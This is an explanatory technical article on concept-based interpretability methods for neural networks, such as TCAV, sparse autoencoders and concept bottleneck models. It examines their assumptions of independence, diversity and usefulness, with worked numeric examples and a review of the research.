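# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: their assumptions, the evidence, and how to test them

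## What a concept-based explanation is and what it assumes

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms of properties that a person can name, such as "striped" or "past tense". A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings. An automatic procedure adjusts these settings on example data until the outputs are mostly right, so nobody writes down the rule that the network follows. Explanation methods either try to recover part of that rule afterwards or constrain the network in advance so that part of it stays readable.

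Many methods explain an image classifier's prediction with a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most. The heatmap shows where the evidence was but not what it was. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that labelled an astronaut on the Moon a "shovel". The paper's concept-based method traced the mistake to two patterns, "dirt" and "ski pants", that tend to appear with shovels in ordinary photographs. Pixel-level explanations also leave viewers to guess at their meaning. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people shown identical explanations of this kind confidently found support for contradictory conclusions.

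Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found four uses: attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar samples that a network forms, representative training examples, and snippets of text that describe a class. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, cover all four by defining a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). This definition admits almost any property, including "has an odd number of bright pixels". For the purpose of judging explanations, a concept is a property a person can name, or a recurring pattern a method finds, that serves as a unit of explanation.

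### Layers, activations and directions

Someone might explain an image classifier's "zebra" predictions by saying that it responds to stripes. The classifier's first layer computes weighted sums of a photograph's pixel values and applies a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same to the results, and so on until the last layer produces one score per class. The list of numbers computed at a given layer is the photograph's activation at that layer. If the layer has 2,000 units, the activation is a point in a 2,000-dimensional space. In later layers, photographs that look alike to people tend to have activations that are close together.

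The explanation "it responds to stripes" becomes testable once "striped" is represented in that space, usually as a direction, called a concept vector. To measure how striped a photograph is, one multiplies each entry of its activation by the matching entry of the concept vector and adds the results. If a layer has two units and the concept vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), a photograph with activation (3, 4) gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Another with activation (4, −3) gets 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, although its activation vector has the same length. To test whether stripes affect the prediction, one can move the activation slightly in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and check whether the zebra score rises.

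### Four ways of getting concepts

An analyst who already has a concept in mind can start from examples of it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. They ran both sets through a trained network and fitted a small linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups of activations apart. The probe's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector at right angles to that surface, pointing to the striped side. They then computed how fast the network's zebra score changes as an activation moves along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this change is positive. Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even a random one, so they refitted each CAV many times, typically 500, against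 fresh random pictures and kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed reliably from 0.5.

Other methods find the concepts without labels. ACE, the algorithm of Ghorbani and colleagues, cuts pictures of one class into segments at three resolutions, feeds each segment to the network and clusters the resulting activations. It then removes outliers and treats each remaining cluster as a concept. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which replaces the clustering with matrix factorisation. ICE stacks the activations into a large table A and finds two smaller tables with no negative entries, U and V, such that A ≈ UVᵀ. The columns of V are the concept vectors, and U holds the amount of each concept at each place in each picture. CRAFT does the same with random crops, and can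 split a confusing concept further by factorising an earlier layer. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that all three methods try to make UVᵀ as close to A as possible, but under different constraints. Clustering allows only one concept per segment, so it cannot describe a segment as both striped and grassy, while non-negative factorisation can. Principal component analysis, which some researchers also use to find concepts, requires the directions to be orthogonal (at right angles) and finds those along which the activations vary most, so it can miss a dog's head in pictures of dogs because every picture has one. On a ResNet50 classifier, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for principal components, 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for clustering.

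Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) carry the same idea to much larger dictionaries, and researchers have used them widely on language models. An SAE approximates each activation x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is its strength on this input. A one-layer encoder computes the strengths, usually as z = ReLU(Wx + b), and the dictionary holds many more directions than x has entries. Training minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

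loss = ‖x − Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The penalty favours descriptions that use few features. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds the activation (3, 4) exactly with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A dictionary that contains (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it exactly with one feature of strength 5, at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the "striped" direction if such activations are common. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, as Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) do in *FaCT*. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the method needs only unlabelled activations and orders of magnitude less computing than training the original network. A person or another model has to name each feature, for instance from the inputs that activate it most, as *Navigating the Concept Space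 of Language Models* (2026) describes.

These methods all work on a trained network, whereas a concept bottleneck model has its concepts built in. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the network into a concept encoder, which turns the image into a short list of concept values, and a label predictor, which predicts the answer from that list alone. For the zebra the list might read "striped 0.9, hooves 0.8, trunk 0.0". They trained the two parts independently, in sequence, or jointly with a weight that trades accuracy on the concepts against accuracy on the answer. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, the joint version had an error of 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network; on grading arthritis in knee x-rays it did slightly better than the ordinary network. The bottleneck got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, whereas linear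 probes on the ordinary network got about 9% wrong, so a network that wasn't trained on a concept may not hold it in a form that a probe can read. A user can also overwrite a concept value and see how the answer changes. Koh and colleagues stress that this shows what the model does with its own value for "striped", not what stripes do in the world. It shows what the model does with "striped" only if the value carries no other information about the answer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) names joint training as a case where the value can carry such information, which is called leakage.

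### Where the three assumptions come from

Every method produces an explanation that lists concepts with a number beside each. People who read the list as an account of the network usually assume that the concepts are independent of one another, that they are diverse (distinct, and together sufficient), and that they are useful building blocks because the network uses them in its computation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) stated most of this early on in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They wanted a network as readable as a linear regression, where every term adds its own amount to the answer. Their model scores an input as Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x), where x is now the input itself, hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present and θᵢ(x) is its weight for inputs like this one. They required any rule for combining the terms to isolate the effect of each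 concept, which excludes, for example, multiplying "striped" by "hooves". This is one form of the independence assumption. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, find a stricter form in bottleneck models, which they say treat concepts as mutually independent. They think this may be valid for visible attributes like colour but is harder to defend for something like shape. Kim and colleagues had already observed that the CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are far from orthogonal, and called that natural.

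Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted concepts to have fidelity, diversity and grounding. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input, which they pursued by training the concepts to rebuild the input. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent an input, and they encouraged this by favoring sparse descriptions. Grounding means that a person can understand each concept immediately, so they showed the training examples that activate each concept most. None of these methods guarantees its goal. A sparse description can still contain near-duplicates, and concepts that rebuild a photograph well may preserve much that is irrelevant to the prediction. According to *Q-SENN* (2023), the first version of their approach also lacked accuracy and did not extend to datasets more complex than MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

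In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) also required completeness, meaning that the concepts together suffice to recover the network's predictions. They criticized TCAV and ACE because ten concepts with high scores may still explain very little. They also penalized similarity between concept vectors, and so sought both halves of diversity. Ghorbani and colleagues used "importance" for the requirement that the network use the concepts, and defined a concept as important for a class if it is necessary for the correct prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues also required that a concept be meaningful and that its examples resemble one another, and they called their list of requirements a starting point.

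The geometric picture behind concept-based explanations has a separate origin in work on word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that a language model's word vectors had regularities such as king − queen ≈ man − woman, as if gender were a fixed step in one direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that activations are sums of a few directions, each standing for one concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues credit its current popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They counted 447 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from two in 2022. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify probes, SAEs or steering, without testing it.

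The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all their concepts as directions, has known counterexamples, such as language models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support and is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. One of their cases shows how much the choice of concept matters. Probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations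 they count as the same.

A space of 2,000 dimensions has room for only 2,000 mutually orthogonal directions, and a network plausibly needs more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are almost orthogonal. Reading one concept then picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. For example, the directions for "striped", "hooves" and "grass" can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, each with length 1, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only "striped" is present at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so all three concepts are read correctly from two dimensions. When "striped" and "hooves" are both present at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of its true strength.

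So the arrangement works if concepts rarely occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that packing rare or unimportant concepts together does the least harm, while frequent and important ones tend to get cleaner directions. How well concepts can be recovered also depends on how they are read. For two rare concepts in a single dimension, Shi, Li and colleagues report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas the best linear readout always loses at least half of the variance. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of storable concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if every concept must be readable linearly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but they thought it "very unclear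 what to generalize to real networks". SAEs assume that it does generalise and that the directions can be recovered.

If networks pack concepts into almost-orthogonal directions, some overlap between those directions is unavoidable, which is in tension with the independence assumption. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) warns that the resulting interference may reduce the interpretability that the linear hypothesis offers.

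### What goes wrong when an assumption fails

When concept vectors overlap, credit cannot be divided between them. Suppose that, for every photograph, the zebra score rises at a rate of 2 along the direction "striped" and does not change along any direction at right angles to it. If the vector for "black and white" has a dot product of 0.8 with "striped", the zebra score also rises along "black and white", at a rate of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Both rates are positive, so both concepts get the maximum TCAV score of 1.0, and an analyst who tested only "black and white" would report that the network relies on black-and-white colouring. Adding the two rates would count most of the effect twice.

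Repeated concepts distort the ranking. If stripes contribute 6 points to the zebra score and a method splits them into three near-copies of 2 points each, "grass" ranks first with 3 points, and the reader concludes that the network mostly recognises the savannah. Missing a concept can be worse. Yeh and colleagues consider a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts are present, where each concept is present with probability one half. Someone who knows all the concepts but one can predict the answer no better than by tossing a coin. Real classifiers probably don't work like this, but the example shows that the share of concepts a method finds is a poor guide to how much of the network's behaviour it explains.

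A concept can explain a network's predictions only if the network uses it, however accurately a probe can detect it. For example, "grass" may be easy to detect in the activations for zebra photographs simply because the photographs contain grass. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, that the information is present, while a claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring how behaviour changes.

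### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. According to *FACE* (2025), a faithful explanation highlights the concepts the model relies on to make its predictions. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already evaluated the two separately, asking whether people can understand an explanation and whether its relevance scores track true importance.

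Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether ACE's concepts are plausible to people and whether the classifier uses them. They showed about 30 people sets of six image segments and asked which one did not belong. People were right 99% of the time for concepts ACE had discovered and 97% for concepts humans had labelled. On average, 56% of participants also described a concept with the same word or a synonym. These figures would look much the same if the classifier ignored the concepts. To test use, the researchers removed the five most important concepts from pictures, and the classifier then failed on more than 80% of those it had previously got right. They also pasted patches of the four most important concepts at random on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, the classifier still gave the right answer for more than 80% of these collages. This is fairly direct support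 for "it recognises zebras by their stripes", though a collage is an odd input and the network may treat ordinary photographs differently.

An explanation can also be faithful but look wrong. The most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected, 48 contained a jersey, and patches of jersey were enough to produce the answer "basketball". A reviewer who kept only the concepts that seemed sensible would have deleted the most informative one. Fel, Picard and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias because the concepts that make sense to humans need not be the ones the model uses.

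The two goals can conflict in the choice of method. Zhang and colleagues found that principal components reproduced the network's predictions best, but they favoured non-negative factorisation, which came close and gave concepts that people could interpret more easily. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues see a more basic problem with methods such as CRAFT. The concepts these methods extract take no part in the prediction, so the importance of each has to be approximated afterwards, and the approximation may not be faithful. They note similar doubts about models with concepts built in.

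### The order of the checks

Some checks make sense only after others. "Independent" has several meanings, and an explanation can pass a test of one and fail a test of another, so the first step is to decide which kind of independence the explanation needs. Then one can measure whether labelled concepts have separate directions and whether changing one concept changes others, since separate directions do not guarantee separate effects. SAEs need an additional check, because their training favours a particular kind of independence whether or not the network has it. Next comes diversity: whether the discovered concepts are distinct and reappear when the procedure is repeated, and whether a surrogate (a simple rule given only the explanation) reproduces the network's output. One can then check the estimated size of each concept's effect against counterfactual inputs, in which one concept has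 changed along with whatever that change would cause. Concept bottleneck models also need a check for leaked information. The last check is whether the concepts are useful, because it is hard to credit a benefit to "striped" without knowing that the unit with that name stands for stripes.

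## Deciding which kind of independence is claimed

The claim that an explanation's concepts are independent may mean any of six things. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, compute the cosine between two concept vectors (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) and take a value near 0 to suggest "orthogonality and independence". Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, call a concept independent if changing the features for other concepts does not affect it.

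Suppose a photograph shows "striped" at strength a and "hooves" at strength b, and one layer of the network represents them as h = au + bv, where u and v are concept vectors of length 1. A probe on the last layer gives the log-odds A for "striped" and B for "hooves". Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, so 0 means 50% and 3 means about 95%. Steering means changing an activation along a feature or concept vector and observing the effect on the network. In the table, Δₐ, Δ_b and Δₐ_b are the changes after steering "striped" alone, "hooves" alone, and both.

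| Claim | Formal statement | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts are uncorrelated in the data | cov(a, b) = 0 | Compare how often the labels occur together and apart |
| Their directions are orthogonal | u · v = 0 | Compute the cosine between concept vectors |
| Each is readable without the other | Some vector r gives r · h = a for every b | Train a probe for one concept and check that it is at chance on the other |
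| Each is changeable without the other (selectivity) | ΔₐB = 0 and Δ_bA = 0 | Steer one concept and measure all the others |
| Their effects add without interaction (disjointness) | Δₐ_bB = ΔₐB + Δ_bB, and the same for A | Steer each concept alone, then both together |
| Neighbouring words or image patches choose their concepts separately | p(z₁, …, z_T) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_T), where z_t lists the feature strengths at place t | Check whether the features at one place predict those next to it |

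Even uncorrelated variables can be dependent. If a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b = a², the two have zero correlation although a determines b completely. The last row concerns independence between positions in one input, which is usually an unstated assumption of the method. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) derives this assumption from the usual SAE penalty, which treats each image patch separately.

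### Overlapping directions that can be read exactly

Let "striped" have the direction (1, 0) and "hooves" the direction (0.6, 0.8), so that

h = a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8) = (a + 0.6b, 0.8b)

The cosine is 0.6, which most people would call badly entangled. Yet both strengths can be read without error:

b = h₂/0.8 and a = h₁ − 0.75h₂

With a = 2 and b = 5, the activation is (5, 4), and the formulas return 2 and 5. They work however often stripes and hooves occur together, so readability doesn't require the concepts to be uncorrelated in the data either.

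Taking the dot product of (5, 4) with the concept vectors would give 5 for "striped" and 6.2 for "hooves". Interference makes both readings too high, by 0.6 times the strength of the other concept. The exact formulas instead use (1, −0.75) for "striped" and (0, 1.25) for "hooves", each of which is orthogonal to the other concept's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calls the concept vectors representation vectors and the vectors used to read them probe vectors. For accurate reading, a concept's representation vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the other concepts' probe vectors, but the angles between the representation vectors matter little. The paper constructs cases in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction and the concepts are still readable.

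However, both probe vectors in the example have length 1.25, so noise in the activation along them grows by a quarter. For two unit vectors with cosine ρ, the factor is 1/√(1 − ρ²), which reaches about 7 at a cosine of 0.99. A high cosine is therefore a reason to expect readings that are sensitive to noise. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves more generally that if all representation and probe vectors must have length close to 1, different concepts need nearly orthogonal directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that when there are more concepts than dimensions, as in the earlier example of three concepts in a plane, changing one concept also affects others.

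Real networks can also learn to tell concepts apart while their activations for those concepts stay geometrically similar. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) trained a network with an extra loss for distinguishing concepts, but the average similarity between different concepts in its activations was still about 0.74, much as in an ordinary network.

A cosine near 0 is also weak evidence of independence. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a value near 0 is expected by chance. Some closely related concepts also have cosines near 0. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) compares vectors for mathematical concepts with those for their parents, the more general concepts they fall under. If the vectors have equal length, its figures imply a cosine of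 roughly 0.1 between a concept and its parent and 0.02 between unrelated concepts. By this measure, a concept and its parent would seem almost unrelated.

The cosine also depends on the coordinates. If we replace h in the example with the pair (h₁ − 0.75h₂, h₂/0.8) and the next layer first undoes the change, the network gives the same outputs, but the two directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), with cosine 0. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that some parts of real networks allow such changes. Language models compare words through lists of numbers called queries and keys, and in the standard design one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by a matching one without changing the model's outputs. Angles between queries therefore depend on which of these equivalent versions of the model is used. According to the paper, a trained network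 does have one particular geometry, but anyone who reports it as something more general should show that it is stable across training runs.

One response is to choose the measure of angle deliberately. Lee and colleagues describe the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues designed to make concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes it as uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the representations, because correlations in the data can distort ordinary angles. Lee and colleagues note that this rescaling can also make random vectors nearly orthogonal. It's a sensible convention, but an orthogonal result under it doesn't establish that the network keeps the concepts separate.

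### Effects that add but are not separate

Now keep the same activations, in which both concepts are perfectly readable, and let the later layers compute

A = 3a and B = 1.5a + 3b

From a = b = 0, raising a by 1 raises B by 1.5, raising b by 1 raises B by 3, and raising both raises B by 4.5, exactly the sum. The effects on A also add, so the two steering operations are perfectly disjoint, and someone who knows their separate effects can predict the effect of any combination. But steering "striped" is not selective, because it raises the network's probability of hooves from 50% to 82%.

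This may not be a fault in the network, which could have learned that striped animals usually have hooves. An accurate explanation should then report that link. It would be wrong to present "striped" and "hooves" as independently controllable because they passed a test for additivity. Mueller and colleagues found almost perfectly additive effects but poor selectivity in language models, even though the features looked well separated when they were read without intervention.

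Testing from a single starting point can produce the opposite failure. Let the two concepts' log-odds be A = 3a + 2ab and B = 3b. From a = b = 0, steering either concept alone leaves the other's log-odds unchanged, so both look selective. But steering both by 1 raises A by 5, whereas steering the first alone by 1 raises it by 3. Selectivity from *every* starting point would rule this out, but nobody can test them all.

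Disjointness also depends on the scale used to measure the effects. In the additive example, raising a increases the probability of hooves by 32 percentage points, raising b increases it by 45, and raising both increases it by only 49, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Mueller and colleagues use log-odds for this reason. A claim that effects "add" or "interact" means little unless the scale is specified.

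The effect of steering also depends on which vector is used. Moving h by the representation vector (1, 0) raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged. Moving it by the probe vector (1, −0.75) raises a by about 1.56 and lowers b by about 0.94. The CAVs of Kim and colleagues are probe vectors, so a high TCAV score for "striped" may partly reflect a change in hooves. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats probes and steering vectors as different kinds of mathematical object, which researchers confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length.

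Being able to read a concept from a network does not guarantee being able to change it, or the reverse. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) observes that a probe may separate two values of a concept even when no single step turns one into the other on every input. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes directions that switch an output verb between singular and plural without indicating whether the input was singular or plural. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) concludes more generally that successful steering identifies a "control handle", but that claiming the model *represents* the concept requires more evidence.

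The six properties can still be related in practice. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument and a small simulation in which errors after an intervention were smaller when features overlapped less. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests steering that is meant to change a concept while keeping the rest of the input fixed. As the concept was made more correlated with the rest of the input, the error against the true answer rose from 0.011 to 0.206, still far below the error from doing nothing. Throughout, a classifier judged every steered sample to have the intended concept, so a test that checked only the target concept would have missed the increase in error.

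The kind of independence an explanation needs depends on its use. Someone who wants to flag photographs with stripes needs only "striped" to be readable. Someone who suppresses "striped" and expects judgements about hooves to stay the same needs selectivity. Dividing a zebra score into contributions that the reader can add up requires the concepts' effects to be additive. Correlations in the data matter most to people trying to find concepts without labels, from statistics alone.

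### What can be recovered in principle

Suppose that "striped" and "hooves" have orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that their strengths a and b are statistically independent and follow the same bell curve centered on 0. Now let c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2. These are also independent, follow the same bell curve and have orthogonal directions, so an analyst who sees only activations has no reason to prefer "striped" and "hooves" to "striped plus hooves" and "striped minus hooves".

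Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond bell curves. A representation is disentangled, in their sense, if a change in one underlying factor changes only one of its entries. Any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density can be recombined in infinitely many ways so that changing any original factor changes every new one, while the data keep exactly the same distribution. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the original factors from the recombined ones, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help.

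The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes, but real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not identify the good models without labels.

Concepts are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, apply this definition to concepts found in a trained network, and allow an answer to differ from the truth only in the order and scale of the concepts. They show that principal component analysis succeeds if the concepts are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie in orthogonal directions. It would fail on the directions (1, 0) and (0.6,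 0.8), which aren't orthogonal. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose readings are statistically independent, can recover such directions, but only if the concepts are independent and at most one is normally distributed. Leemann and colleagues also propose two methods that allow dependent concepts, provided that, for example, each concept affects different pixels. All four results assume as many concepts as dimensions, so they don't apply to a network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

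Causal representation learning, which studies when one can recover underlying causes from data, offers other assumptions that suffice. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images in which some factors change and the rest stay the same. If only "striped" changes between two images, then in the rival description both "striped plus hooves" and "striped minus hooves" change, so knowing that exactly one factor changed is enough to reject that description. The theorem requires knowing how many factors changed, but not which ones. It also requires independent, continuous factors, a smooth and reversible process that turns factors into images, and enough variety in which factors stay the same to single out each one. The paper concedes that these conditions may not hold in practice, but in experiments with over 15,000 models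 the method reliably learned disentangled representations, estimating the number of changes from the data. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses what each of three kinds of supervision guarantees: labels for some factors, pairs that match on a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

Labels don't remove the problem if two concepts always occur together. In the example with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), suppose that a = b in every photograph. Every activation is then a multiple of (1.6, 0.8), and the probe vectors (0.625, 0), (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75) all recover the strength of "striped" perfectly. Now add one photograph with stripes at strength 1 and no hooves, whose activation is (1, 0). The three probes give 0.625, 0 and 1, so only the last is still correct. Mueller and colleagues argue more generally that no method can separate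 completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of exceptions to the correlation make it possible in theory.

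## Checking whether labelled concepts have separate directions

An analyst who has labelled examples of "striped" and "hooves" can learn a vector for each concept and measure the angle between them. The angle is hard to interpret because it depends on the network, on how often the concepts occur together and on how the analyst fitted the vectors. Most of the work in this check is separating these influences.

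### The procedure

1. For each concept, collect positive examples, which show it, and negative examples, which are usually random pictures.
2. Fit a CAV on one layer, measure the probe's accuracy on held-out pictures, and repeat with about 30 different negative sets.
3. Compute the cosine between the CAVs of every two concepts, averaged over the repeats.
4. Compute the correlation between every two concepts' labels in the data, and compare the two tables.
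5. Compute each concept's TCAV score for the class of interest, and compare it with the scores of random vectors.

The positive examples should differ in everything except the concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that their CAV for "hedge" resembled the one for "sidewalk", probably because many of their hedge pictures also showed a path or road.

The cosine between two CAVs can depend heavily on how they are fitted. Logistic regression is the main classifier in the official TCAV software, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). Other researchers use the difference between the mean activations of the positive and negative examples. Suppose that a network represents "striped" and "hooves" by the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), that half of the photographs show each concept, and that 80% of striped photographs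 show hooves, against 20% of the others. The mean activation is (1, 0.8) with stripes and (0, 0.2) without, so the mean difference for "striped" is (1, 0.6). For "hooves" it is (0.6, 1). Their cosine is 1.2/1.36 ≈ 0.88, although the network's own directions are orthogonal. Logistic regression can detect stripes from the first number alone and hooves from the second alone, so its CAVs have a cosine of 0.

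Mean differences and classifier CAVs can give cosines of opposite sign. If concepts occur independently and have the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, the mean differences recover those directions, whose cosine is 0.6. The classifier's CAVs are instead the probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), whose cosine is −0.6. A matrix of cosines therefore means little unless its author reports how the vectors were fitted.

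The label correlations in step 4 help to explain an overlap between directions. A high cosine between two concepts' mean differences may come entirely from the data if the concepts often occur together. It is much better evidence that the network represents them similarly if their labels are uncorrelated.

The TCAV score for a class is

TCAV = (number of the class's inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of the class's inputs), where S(x) = g(x) · v

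Here v is the CAV and g(x) is the gradient, which lists how fast the class score rises with each entry of the activation. The product S(x) is the directional derivative. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and three zebra photographs have gradients (2, 1), (1, −3) and (0.5, 0.2), the derivatives are 2, −1.8 and 0.46. Two of the three are positive, so the score is 2/3.

To test the score, Nicolson and colleagues also fitted CAVs that separate one set of random pictures from another. They used Welch's t-test to compare the mean score of 30 concept CAVs with that of the random CAVs, and called a concept significant at p < 0.01. The mean random score, which they call the null, is usually close to 0.5. A significant result rules out a meaningless vector, but the vector may still represent two concepts.

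TCAV can work well when the examples are good. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name printed at the bottom. For each network, they replaced the caption with a random word at a different rate. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the image or the caption. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed this approximate ground truth. They made the caption examples by shuffling all the other pixels, which probably helped because it separated the two concepts even where the training data did not.

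### Entanglement in a network with known concepts

Nicolson and colleagues define a CAV as entangled with a second concept if every activation with that concept has a larger dot product with the CAV than every activation without it. Real activations rarely separate so completely, so the researchers compared distributions of dot products and used the cosines between CAVs as a summary.

They built a synthetic dataset, Elements, in which each picture contains four objects with a chosen colour, shape, texture and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so a network has to use the concepts to classify accurately. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" was not positive. In the second, only triangles could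 be red, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were, and the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive colours had negative cosine similarities, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" also scored high, although colour is irrelevant to the class. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the high score for "red" to the entangled CAVs, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. That result shows the network didn't need red, but it doesn't quite rule out that red raised the class score, since every red object in that dataset was a triangle.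 Either way, the TCAV score could not distinguish a network that uses red from one that doesn't.

### Layers and locations

A CAV belongs to one layer, so the "striped" CAVs of two layers may not be equivalent. Nicolson and colleagues call them consistent if adding the first vector in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the second in the later layer, for every input. They proved that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a periodic function whose period is the earlier CAV, a form that a trained network is unlikely to have. In their experiments, some error remained even when they optimised the later vector to match the earlier one, though ordinary CAVs matched better than random vectors did.

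As a result, TCAV scores for one concept can contradict each other across layers. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, "cross" appeared to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the probes for shapes were over 93% accurate in both. To measure how common this is, the researchers took the share of layers whose score lies above the null and computed |2 × (share − 0.5)|. The result is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if six of eight lie above the null, and 0 if the layers split evenly. The mean was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. Even splits were rare (5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively), but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less. An analyst who tests only one layer therefore has a real chance of reporting the wrong sign.

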